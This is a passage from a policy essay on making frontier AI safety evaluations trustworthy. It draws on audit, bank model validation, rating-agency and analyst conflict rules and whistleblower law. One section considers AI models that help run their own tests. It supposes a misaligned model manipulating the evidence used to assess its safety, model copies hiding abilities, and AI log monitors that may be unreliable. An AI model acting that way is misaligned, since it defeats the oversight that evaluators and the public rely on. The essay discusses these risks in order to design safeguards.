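This looks a lot like the three lines with an outside check added, and it is the closest the industry has come to a collective promise of internal audit, but the promise is loose. The accord requires the outside auditor and the board committee to be independent but not the internal team, which could report to the executive who runs the evaluations. If the team also fixes the problems it finds, it will soon be auditing its own fixes, which the institute's 12-month rule is meant to prevent. Kumari notes in *US AI accord*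 that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, only to meet regularly and set standards.

The accord is voluntary, and none of the six companies seems to have said publicly which team will do this work. Large companies such as Google and Meta presumably have internal financial auditors, but those auditors may not know how to trace a missing test run. The government's follow-up has been general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new interagency "Super Intelligence Force", announced by Trump on October 4, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

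Commitment 8 of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board, or an equivalent body, assurance that the company's processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws on the code, separates this assurance role from oversight, ownership and support, so the person who owns a risk does not also vouch for how it is managed. Under the code, developers can assign the role to a full audit department or something much smaller. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Commitment 8.

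Anthropic has promised regular internal reviews of how it carries out its safety policy, along with the roughly annual outside review of procedure. It has not said who will conduct the internal reviews, and it does not appear to have published a result from the outside one. Reviewing procedure can be useful because most of the checks in the 40-task table concern procedure. But a reviewer who checks only whether staff followed the rules will not flag a failure to set a fixed number of attempts if no rule required it. Internal auditors are also supposed to assess whether the rules are good enough.

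### Bank model validators and laboratory quality units

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for years. They use statistical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default, and the people who build a model are poorly placed to find its faults. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance (SR 11-7) that called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get the model changed. The regulators said validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. They also noted that people have stronger incentives to challenge a model when compensation practices support it.

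The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April. Validators still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the company to get changes made. But the regulators now say that validation quality depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) says the agencies plan to request information about those systems.

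In banks that involve internal audit, the auditors generally check whether validation is rigorous rather than repeat the validators' work. A frontier developer that copied this arrangement would need two new teams, one to test the evaluations and another to check that the first team's work is rigorous. The 40-task example suggests that the first team would be harder to staff, because its members would have to know whether five attempts were enough.

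Validators at banks can also compare a model's forecasts with what later happened. They might find, for example, that 4% of borrowers defaulted when the model predicted 2%. AI developers can sometimes do this for minor misuse, but not for the catastrophes they most want to prevent, so they have to rely more on checking how the evaluators reached their answer.

A validation team can still give in to pressure from a business unit in a hurry. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades after adopting a new model to measure their risk. According to the bank's own inquiry, its validators approved the model under pressure from the unit that wanted to use it, and missed errors in its spreadsheets. They approved it less than a year after SR 11-7 was issued.

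Laboratory safety studies are a closer match, because their product is also a test result. In the 1970s the US Food and Drug Administration found unreliable and sometimes fraudulent animal studies in support of new products, and it responded with rules on good laboratory practice. Under one of them, 21 CFR 58.35, every laboratory must have a quality assurance unit. For each study, this unit must be entirely separate from the staff who direct and conduct it. The unit:

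- keeps a copy of the study's written plan
- inspects the work while it is going on and reports serious problems to management immediately
- checks that nobody departed from the plan without authorization and documentation
- compares the final report with the raw data
- signs a statement, which goes into the report, giving the dates of its inspections

The unit would have caught most of what went wrong in the 40-task test, even though it does not decide whether a chemical is safe. Its inspectors would have found the extra runs in the raw data and a dated explanation for any change to the plan. Its main weakness, which the developers' current approach shares, is that it reports to management, not to a board. The FDA can also inspect the laboratory and may read the unit's files, which gives the unit a reason to be thorough.

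An AI developer could adopt most of these rules within months, since they require good records more than rare expertise. They would work less well for exploratory testing, where evaluators follow up on what a model does and so cannot write the whole plan in advance. Staff could still record each change to the plan and the reason for it.

### When AI models do the evaluating

Separation of duties relies on the second person having different interests from the first and making different mistakes. This is less likely to hold when AI models help write tests, run them or grade the answers. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations and analyze the results. The company did not consider this a significant risk with that model, but recognized that a misaligned model could influence the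 systems meant to measure it.

In the July 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic describes a scenario in which AI systems widely used inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and "the evidence used to assess their safety". Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic says, they may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and developers should then consider whether that evidence can be trusted. This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers do not.

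Two copies of the same model are not independent reviewers. If one copy writes an evaluation's 40 tasks and another grades the answers, both may misinterpret the same instruction, and if the model tended to hide its abilities, both might help hide them. An older model that grades its successor is somewhat more independent, though it may have been trained on similar data and share its successor's blind spots.

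An auditor would therefore want to know which model touched each part of the test, and whether it could have edited the logs. She could also have a person regrade a random sample. If the model had misgraded 10 of the 200 attempts, a person who checked 50 of the 200 would have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one misgraded attempt. The person would still have to recognize the error, which becomes less likely as the answers become harder for people to follow. Developers can also have another organization grade outputs, as Anthropic did with Dyno Therapeutics for its RNA task.

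Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by staff and models. This makes sense because no human team could read that much. But if the AI searching the logs is the model under test, or one closely related to it, someone independent needs to test how well it searches, for example by planting a few known violations in the logs and counting how many it finds.

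### Expertise, delay and founders

One objection to a separate team is that few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. The shortage matters most for audits that second-guess evaluators' scientific judgments, and much less for a team that begins by checking plans, logs and drafts. A developer could start with that kind of team and borrow a virologist or a hacker when the team had a question about the records.

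Delay is a harder problem. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws that required staff to repeat an assessment. He replies that rushing is expensive too, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. This example gives him little support, because an auditor of safety tests would probably not have checked Bard's facts. A better reply is that auditors can inspect tests as they run, as laboratory units do, which would leave them little to do at the end. A six-to-eight-week review that began only when testing ended would take up 38% to 51% of a 110-day release cycle.

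The most serious difficulty is keeping the auditors independent. Executives can informally influence auditors who formally answer to the board, as they have at banks. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because the staff who brought in revenue had more status than those who checked them. An auditor at an AI developer would face a similar gap in status when telling a celebrated founder, who may also be a billionaire, that the evidence supporting a launch was weak.

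In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Schuett uses the episode to show how much it matters when directors know less than executives, although he warns that many details are not public. The episode can also suggest that directors need more than information. They had learned enough to act, but they lost anyway because staff and investors sided with Altman. Better information from an auditor would have helped them make their case, but it would not have given them more power.

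A developer can reduce this weakness by having the board committee set the audit team's budget and pay, and meet the head of audit without executives present. Neither measure would help if the directors defer to the founder. Schuett accepts that companies also need outside auditors, and expects governments will eventually have to regulate frontier developers, perhaps by requiring internal audit. Until they do, a chief executive who dislikes the audit team's findings can press the board to shrink the team.

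## The case for rules like those on credit rating agencies and research analysts

An internal audit team could find the missing 23 in the 40-task test, but the auditors may own the same shares as the evaluator they are checking. A third group of critics would start with those financial interests. In their view, an evaluator issues ratings. She tells people who cannot run the tests themselves that a model is safe enough, much as a credit analyst tells investors that a bond is. Finance adopted rules for its raters after a series of scandals, and these critics want similar rules for evaluators.

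Executives deciding whether to release a model, customers using it and governments preparing for its misuse all rely on its safety evaluation. Since Anthropic's share offering, so does anyone whose pension fund owns the stock. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained in August that the companies racing to build the most powerful models also evaluate their safety, decide which failures matter and determine what the public learns about them.

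### Who has argued for it

The comparison with rating agencies goes back at least to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The paper proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers, and it cited the rating agencies' failure before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had given the agencies official status in the 1970s without supervising them directly. Courts had accepted the agencies' argument that ratings were opinions protected as free speech, and the agencies faced little competition.

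Later work borrows particular rules. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines companies such as Scale AI that rank models on private test questions, and raises the concern that developers will spend money with them to secure good rankings. It suggests barriers like those between the divisions of a bank, and a "Financial Incentive Statement" in which the evaluator declares its conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, points to the disclosures that academic researchers already make.

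*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, limits on what else an auditor may sell to the company it audits, and disclosure of financial and advisory ties. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) agreed that an organization should not provide services to a developer and later audit it.

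Each of these works applies a few of finance's rules, mainly to outside organizations. None makes the full case for binding a developer's own evaluators, so that case has to be built from the rules themselves. Some remedies also work poorly for in-house staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that disclosure and recusal can manage the financial conflicts of independent evaluators. But if all 30 members of an in-house team own shares in the developer, recusal would leave nobody to run the tests.

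### What the rules require

#### Credit rating agencies

Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominate the business of rating bonds. According to Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, investors mostly paid for ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. Some investors had been using ratings without paying for them. The change gave the agencies access to nonpublic information, but it also gave them a reason to please the companies they rated.

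Rating errors spread widely because laws and regulations used ratings, for example to set how much capital a bank must hold. Enron and WorldCom kept high ratings until a few days before they filed for bankruptcy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. The agencies then gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The SEC tightened its rules in *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009), citing concerns about the integrity of the agencies' procedures, and Congress went further in 2010.

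Section 15E of the Securities Exchange Act, the main statute on credit rating agencies, forbids the SEC and the states to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them, so the rules deal with conflicts of interest and procedure. The same approach would suit AI evaluation, because experts still disagree about how to test AI systems and a regulator would struggle to prescribe a method.

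Rule 17g-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), sorts conflicts by severity. An agency may take fees from the companies it rates if it discloses this conflict and manages it. It may not issue a rating at all if:

- the analyst, or the person who approves the rating, directly owns securities of the rated company
- anyone who helps determine ratings or rating methods discussed the fee
- the agency advised the company on its structure, assets or activities
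- the analyst or approver accepted gifts from the company, apart from items worth up to $25 in the course of normal business, such as at meetings
- anyone who works on ratings or methods also takes part in sales or marketing

Under section 15E, every agency must have a compliance officer, who may not rate anything, help design rating methods, work in sales or set pay for anyone outside her staff. Her pay must not depend on the agency's financial results. She must also set up a procedure for confidential, anonymous complaints from employees.

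Rule 17g-7 (eCFR, *Disclosure requirements*) governs what a credit rating agency publishes with a rating. The person responsible must attest in a signed statement that no other business activity influenced the rating, that it rests solely on the merits of what the agency rated, and that it is an independent evaluation. The agency must also list up to five assumptions that would change the rating most if they were wrong, and show the effect of each with specific examples.

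Under the look-back rule, if an analyst joins a company that she helped rate during the previous year, the agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating. If it did, Rule 17g-8 requires the agency to revise or reaffirm the rating promptly. If the agency has done neither within 15 days, it must publicly place the rating under review and explain why. Section 15E also requires agencies to report certain job moves to the SEC, which publishes them.

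The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) also requires agencies to rotate staff. A lead analyst may work on the same company for at most four years, other analysts for five, and the people who approve ratings for seven. They may not work on that company again for two years. Small agencies can apply for exemptions from the rotation rule. When an analyst leaves, the agency must review the analyst's previous two years of work.

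#### Research analysts

Research analysts at investment banks advise investors on which shares to buy. During the dot-com boom, some analysts publicly recommended companies that they disparaged in private, while their banks earned fees from those companies. Regulators responded with the Global Research Analyst Settlement, which bound twelve large banks, some from 2003 and others from 2004, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The settlement kept bankers out of decisions about analysts' pay and, in many cases, required a lawyer or compliance officer to chaperone conversations between analysts and bankers.

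The SEC agreed in December 2025 to release the banks from the settlement, and a federal court approved the change, according to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda called the requirements "outdated and costly," as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025).

FINRA's own Rule 2241, which dates from 2015, still applies. It requires firms to adopt written policies that identify and manage conflicts in research, and National Law Review lists the topics they must cover, including who supervises the analysts, who sets the research budget and how analysts may trade. Investment bankers may not review a report before publication. A committee that reports to the board and includes no bankers must review analysts' pay every year and consider the quality of their work. A company may check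 facts in an analyst's draft report about it, but may not see the recommendation.

The SEC's Regulation AC, adopted in 2003, requires a research analyst to certify in each report that it accurately reflects her personal views. She must also either certify that no part of her pay depends on those views or disclose the payment and warn readers that it could influence her.

#### Auditors

Several of Enron's finance staff, including its chief accounting officer, had come from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Auditors may find it hard to challenge a former colleague, and the former colleague knows how they work. Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore introduced a one-year cooling-off period. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked on the company's audit while at the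 firm during the year before the new audit began.

The person can still take the job, but the accounting firm then loses the client for a while, which gives both the firm and the company a reason to discourage the move.

### The rules applied to an AI evaluator

The table shows how the main rules would apply to evaluators. Its last column covers developers' published safety policies and reported staff rules, but a company may have other rules that it does not publish.

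| Finance rule | Failure it answers | Equivalent for an AI evaluator | Has a developer published one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct ownership of the rated company | Raters could profit from their own ratings | No shares in the developer or its rivals for evaluators or for whoever approves the assessment | Anthropic, but only for outsiders who review its Risk Reports |
| No part in fee talks or sales | Raters knew what a client was worth and felt pressure to keep it | Evaluators stay out of sales, launch marketing and revenue forecasts | None found |
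| No rating of the agency's own advice | Agencies helped banks design securities and then rated them | Nobody tests a safeguard that she helped design | Google DeepMind in part, since a group outside the model team runs assurance tests |
| Limits on gifts | Companies could win goodwill cheaply | Outside evaluators accept no paid travel or free computing beyond what the test needs | None found |
| Compliance officer with no ratings work and no profit-linked pay | Officers who objected could lose money | The safety policy officer is paid in cash and approves no launches | None found; Anthropic's officer approves deployments |
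| Signed attestation | No individual vouched for a rating | The lead evaluator signs the results in the system card | None found |
| Look-back review | Analysts pleased a company and then joined it | A colleague rescores an evaluator's recent tests when she joins a product team | None found |
| Analyst rotation | Long relationships made raters less critical | The lead evaluator for each risk changes after a few releases | None found |
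| Pay review without bankers | Bankers rewarded analysts who helped them win business | Product leaders have no say in evaluators' pay or promotion | None found |
| One-year cooling-off period | Auditors checked the work of former colleagues | An outside evaluator stops reviewing a developer for a year after one of its staff takes a senior post there | None found |
| No trading on pending ratings | Raters knew of price-moving news before the market | Nobody trades, bets or leaks on the basis of unreleased results | OpenAI bars staff from using confidential information for personal gain; Anthropic restricts share sales |

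The most useful rule for the 40-task test may be the requirement to list the assumptions that matter most. An evaluator who reported only the one-attempt score of 17 could honestly sign an attestation if she believed that one attempt was the right measure. But her list of assumptions would have to include the number of attempts and show that five would put the score above the threshold. A reader could then see the problem without knowing her motives.

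Under Rule 17g-8, agencies must also publish material changes to their methods, with the reasons for them, and apply a new method consistently to current and future ratings. Under a similar rule, a developer that switched from one attempt to five would have to rescore its existing models. If an older model's score rose from 16 to 21 under the new method, the developer would have to explain why it was still selling that model with its old safeguards.

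A look-back review would take little work if the developer kept good logs. At the release rate cited earlier, an evaluator tests about three models a year, and a colleague could rescore a sample of the tests in a few days. The rule matters more inside a developer than at a rating agency, because an evaluator may need only a transfer request to join the team that builds the model.

Rotation fits less well. A four-year rotation period would span about 13 releases, and few people have been testing frontier models for that long. A developer could instead change the lead evaluator after three releases, but Charnock and colleagues point out that rotation breaks continuity and that new evaluators have to learn the developer's systems. If only two people in the company understand virology tests, rotation would mean that they swap places.

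The American rules make allowances for size, too. Section 15E lets the SEC exempt small agencies from having to separate ratings from sales, and from some limits on the compliance officer. A developer with a six-person evaluation team would need similar allowances, but the largest developers would have trouble arguing that they can't afford more staff.

Requiring chaperones, as the settlement did, would be a mistake. An evaluator may need to ask an engineer several times a day why a run crashed or which snapshot to load, and waiting for a lawyer would slow her down without making the test less biased. According to Ropes & Gray, the banks had complained that the settlement impeded harmless conversations that the later Rule 2241 permits. A developer could model its policy on Rule 2241 by letting engineers supply and correct facts but barring them from commenting on the score or the conclusion.

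### Shares and pay

The ownership rule is the hardest to copy, because developers use shares to recruit staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies, so the problem extends to outsiders who might replace in-house staff. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should avoid payments that depend on the evaluation's outcome. Shares are arguably such a payment, since their value depends partly on whether the developer releases the model.

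The simplest option is to ban evaluators from owning the developer's shares. The developer would pay them entirely in cash and require them to sell any shares they already own. Replacing $500,000 of shares a year for each of 50 evaluators would cost $25 million a year, or about 0.03% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. The evaluators would bear most of the cost because they would miss any rise in the share price. If the price tripled, engineers whose work was no harder would become much richer than the evaluators, and some of the best evaluators would ask to transfer.

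Selling existing shares also takes time and may trigger tax. US federal officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict can defer capital gains tax, but a developer cannot offer its staff that relief. Under the Anthropic schedule described above, an employee who began with $2 million of eligible shares and sold all she could after the first quarterly results would still hold $1.1 million worth at the offer price. A 5% fall from that price would cost her $55,000. Anthropic could let evaluators sell sooner, but this would cause some resentment among other staff.

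The ban should also cover rivals' shares. An evaluator who joined from another developer may still own stock there and would gain if her new employer had to delay a launch. That gives her an incentive to exaggerate danger, whereas rating agencies worry mainly about ratings that are too generous.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the evaluator's assets without telling her what it buys or sells. The trustee can diversify gradually, which avoids a forced sale on a fixed date. The trust works badly at first because she knows which shares she put in. For this reason, US government rules for officials' blind trusts treat the original holdings as a conflict until the trustee reports that it has sold them or that they are worth less than $1,000. Unvested shares can't go into the trust because the evaluator does not yet own them. The trustee also charges a fee, which at 1% would be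 $20,000 a year on $2 million.

Delayed vesting lets the evaluator keep her shares but makes her wait for them, perhaps until three years after the release she worked on. By then, the share price may reflect whether the model turned out to be dangerous. But serious accidents are rare. If delaying a release would permanently cut the share price by 5% and a serious accident would halve it, an evaluator with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if her truthful warning delayed the release and $1 million if there were an accident. Waiting would then give her a financial reason to report the danger only if she thought the chance of an accident was above 10%, although most people would want to hear about a 1% chance.

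If the 5% fall is temporary, she would no longer lose by delaying the launch. But a developer that loses customers to a faster rival may never win them back. Long vesting also makes it more expensive for her to resign in protest. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes liability insurance for a similar purpose, since an insurer would stake its own capital on its assessment of the risk. Unlike an evaluator with one employer, an insurer can spread that risk over many clients.

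The remaining option is to let people outside the product side set evaluators' pay, as Rule 2241 does for research analysts. A committee of the board could decide evaluators' bonuses and promotions based on whether colleagues could reproduce their results and whether later tests revealed capabilities they had missed. This would cost the developer little money and remove the pressure that a manager can apply every day. However, the committee would know less about the evaluators' work than their managers do. Evaluators would also keep their shares in the developer, and committee members might own shares too.

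The best arrangement is probably to pay new awards in cash, have staff sell their old shares gradually, and keep product leaders off the pay committee. Until the old shares are sold, the system card could disclose how much staff hold without naming anyone. To invent an example, "Of the 34 people who ran these tests, 31 held shares, with a median value of $1.5 million" would be far more informative than "Some staff own shares".

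Rule 17g-5 also applies to whoever approves a rating, and this part of the rule would be the most disruptive for AI developers. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei would have to sell his shares or stop judging whether risk assessments are adequate. He would probably not sell, so someone who owns no shares would have to make that judgement instead.

### Trading on unreleased results

Even if a developer stops paying evaluators in shares, they may still have confidential information that they could trade on or leak. Rule 17g-4, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), requires rating agencies to have procedures to prevent staff from trading on confidential information they learn through rating work, and from leaking a pending rating inside or outside the agency.

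OpenAI has already dismissed an employee for misusing confidential company information. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told staff early in 2026 that the employee had used the information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events. OpenAI's policies forbid staff to use such information for personal gain, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or trades, and nothing public suggests that the employee worked on safety evaluations.

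An evaluator would be well placed to make such bets. Suppose that a contract pays $1 if her employer does not release a model by the end of the year, and that it costs 20 cents because most traders expect the launch. After seeing a score above the threshold, she buys 50,000 contracts for $10,000. If the result delays the release past the end of the year, they will pay $50,000. She would make a profit of $40,000 from the same alarming result that would hurt an evaluator who owned shares.

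Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that prediction markets have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets serve as a "signal". A sudden change in the odds could alert the public to a danger that the developer was hiding. But an evaluator can influence the event she is betting on. If she has bought 50,000 contracts that pay out on a dangerous result before the tests finish, she has a reason to give the model five attempts instead of one. A reporting channel would get the warning out without giving her a financial incentive to create it.

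Rules that cover only the employer's shares would miss both these bets and trades in other companies' securities. News that a model can break into well-defended networks might move the share prices of security firms. In 2024 a US jury found a former executive at the drug company Medivation liable for insider trading after he used confidential news about his employer to buy options in a different drug company. Developers should therefore ban any bet or trade that uses confidential information, rather than only trades in listed securities.

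The problem grows when a developer goes public. Insider-trading law also covers sales of private shares, but employees of private companies can usually sell only when the company arranges it. Employees of a listed company can sell on any trading day, and a test result that will delay an important product is likely to matter to investors. The 200 or more people who read each full Anthropic Risk Report are useful critics, but each of them may also learn something that is not public. Banning them from trading from the day they receive the report until Anthropic publishes the important findings would reduce the risk without reducing the number of critics.

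Trading plans help, but US rules let an employee adopt one only while she is unaware of important unpublished information. An evaluator who spends most of each release cycle looking at unpublished scores has few chances to do so.

Plans have another weakness specific to people who produce the news. An evaluator whose plan will sell $2 million of shares on March 10 cannot change that date, but she may be able to delay an alarming score until March 12 by asking for another week of testing. If the plan spread the sale over 50 weeks, she would sell $40,000 of shares at a time, and a week's delay would save her only $2,000 if the price fell 5%. The developer could also have someone else set the reporting date before testing begins.

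### Where the analogy fails

Two prohibitions in Rule 17g-5 do not work for in-house evaluators, because the developer employs them, whereas a rating agency is a separate company paid by the one it rates. The first forbids an agency to rate anyone associated with it. If developers followed that rule, they would have to stop evaluating their own models. The second bars an agency from rating a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the last financial year, which would rule out an in-house evaluator, whose whole salary comes from the developer. Both prohibitions are written for raters that are separate from the companies they rate, so they support using outside evaluators instead.

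An employed evaluator's conflict of interest is in one respect more severe than a rating agency's. If Moody's loses a client, it still has thousands of others, but an evaluator who falls out with her employer may lose her income, unvested shares and access to the models she studies.

But a developer has more reason than a bond issuer to want accurate results. A bond issuer mostly wants a good rating to show investors, while a developer uses the results itself to decide what safeguards a model needs. Its interest in accuracy is weakest when it turns the results into a public claim, which favors the rules that govern publication. The attestation would need new wording, since an employee cannot honestly call her work an independent evaluation of her employer. She could instead certify that the report reflects her own views and includes every run.

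Rules for research analysts need the least adaptation, because they already apply to employees whose firm profits from a favorable opinion. The rules that stop bankers from setting analysts' pay or reviewing their drafts can easily be adapted to stop product leaders from doing the same to evaluators. The ban on testing one's own safeguards and the ban on trading also apply unchanged. Gift limits and the Sarbanes-Oxley cooling-off period are mainly useful for outside evaluators. If a developer hires an executive from an outside evaluator, barring that evaluator for a year could remove one of the few organizations competent to do a review, so the developer might do better to exclude only the executive's former team.

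Even the comparison with analysts is imperfect. An analyst who criticizes a company may cost her bank that company's business, but an evaluator's bad result can delay the product her employer depends on. The evaluator is likely to face greater pressure, so rules that were adequate for banks may be too weak for developers.

Enforcement is the other big difference. If an agency breaks the rules separating ratings from sales and this affects a rating, the SEC has to suspend or revoke its registration. A developer that adopts the same rules voluntarily can waive them the week before a launch. Publishing the rules would help, particularly at a listed company, where investors might sue if it falsely attested that it had followed them. But outsiders would usually learn of a breach only if someone inside reported it. Rule 2241 forbids a bank from retaliating against an analyst for an unfavorable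 report, and an evaluator would need at least as much protection before reporting that her manager had asked for a lower score.

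## The case for protecting evaluators who report concerns

A manager who asks an evaluator for a lower score is unlikely to report herself, and nobody outside the company can see the request. Whistleblower groups and some former staff of AI developers therefore consider an evaluator's freedom to report more important than the other controls. They want confidentiality agreements not to apply when an evaluator has good reason to believe that a model is dangerous.

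An evaluator sees a dangerous result on the day the test finishes, along with any runs that her colleagues left out. Executives may see a summary days later, and the public may have to wait for the system card. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that such employees see AI's risks first but cannot speak freely about them. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, but building a dangerous model may not break any law.

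Protecting staff who report concerns helps only if an honest person knows the facts. In the 40-task cyberattack test, the colleague who ran the attempts knew that the model had solved 23 tasks with five attempts, so she could report that the evaluator had published a score of only 17. If the evaluator had run the test alone, no one else would have known. Protection therefore can't replace separating duties so that more than one person knows the results.

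### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn" letter

Developers use two kinds of agreement to limit what staff say. A confidentiality agreement bars them from revealing nonpublic information, such as the score of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, even if the criticism is true and is based on public facts.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. That is about 20 times what the evaluator in the invented example would lose if her result delayed a launch.

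After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to drop non-disparagement terms that bar criticism over risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. Their most contentious request was that developers not punish staff who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

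Developers have mostly granted the first request, at least on paper. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* now rules out such terms where they could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and staff may reveal the existence of any non-disparagement clause in their agreements. But this promise does not cover confidentiality, so a former evaluator who is free to criticize Anthropic's testing may still be unable to publish the test results behind her criticism.

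Sayidali and colleagues think retaliation remains a problem. They cite a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accuses her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and neither, probably, can most of her former colleagues, who have to decide whether to raise the next concern.

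### What American law protects

A developer may lawfully require evaluators to keep scores, prompts and code secret. The law makes exceptions for disclosing certain facts to certain people, so an evaluator has to consider both what she discloses and to whom.

#### California's SB 53

The exception that best fits evaluators is in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which closely describes an evaluator's job. One example of such an incident is a model helping someone carry out a deadly biological attack.

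Such an employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
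- The developer has broken SB 53's other rules for frontier developers.

The second ground is often easier to use. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, so an evaluator can report that failure without predicting a disaster that kills 50 people. But Anthropic complies with the law through separate documents, so a breach of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is not automatically a breach of SB 53.

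The colleague in the 40-task test would have a borderline case. If the framework did not require the developer to report both scores, she would have to argue that publishing only 17 was misleading. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators exempted a developer's misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The evaluator could say that counting one attempt was reasonable.

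The ban on retaliation covers any developer that trains a large enough model. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which an evaluator can use if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. They must update her every month on the investigation and the actions they have taken in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

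An evaluator who sues for retaliation has to show that her report contributed to the developer's decision to punish her. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. For example, if her manager dismissed her two weeks after the report and complained in an email that she had "gone over my head", the developer would need strong evidence that it had an unrelated reason to dismiss her. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and has to consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from reporting concerns.

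The main criticism of SB 53 is that its whistleblower protections leave people out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors. These changes have little effect on in-house evaluators and a greater effect on potential witnesses around them. For example, an engineer who maintains the logs might notice that the model began 212 attempts but the results file contains only 200. Assessing risk is not her job, so SB 53's special protection may not cover her. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that are legal.

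#### Securities and labor law

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from telling the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule through the wording of its contracts alone. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle charges over agreements that barred staff from disclosing confidential information and made no exception for disclosures to the SEC.

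The rule covers private companies too. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected staff members' right to make lawful disclosures.

Securities law helps an evaluator only if the company also misled investors about the safety problem. If Anthropic told shareholders that a model had stayed below a threshold, and the evaluator knew the company had hidden a score above it, she would have a plausible case. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when those penalties exceed $1 million, which can give an evaluator a financial interest in finding a violation.

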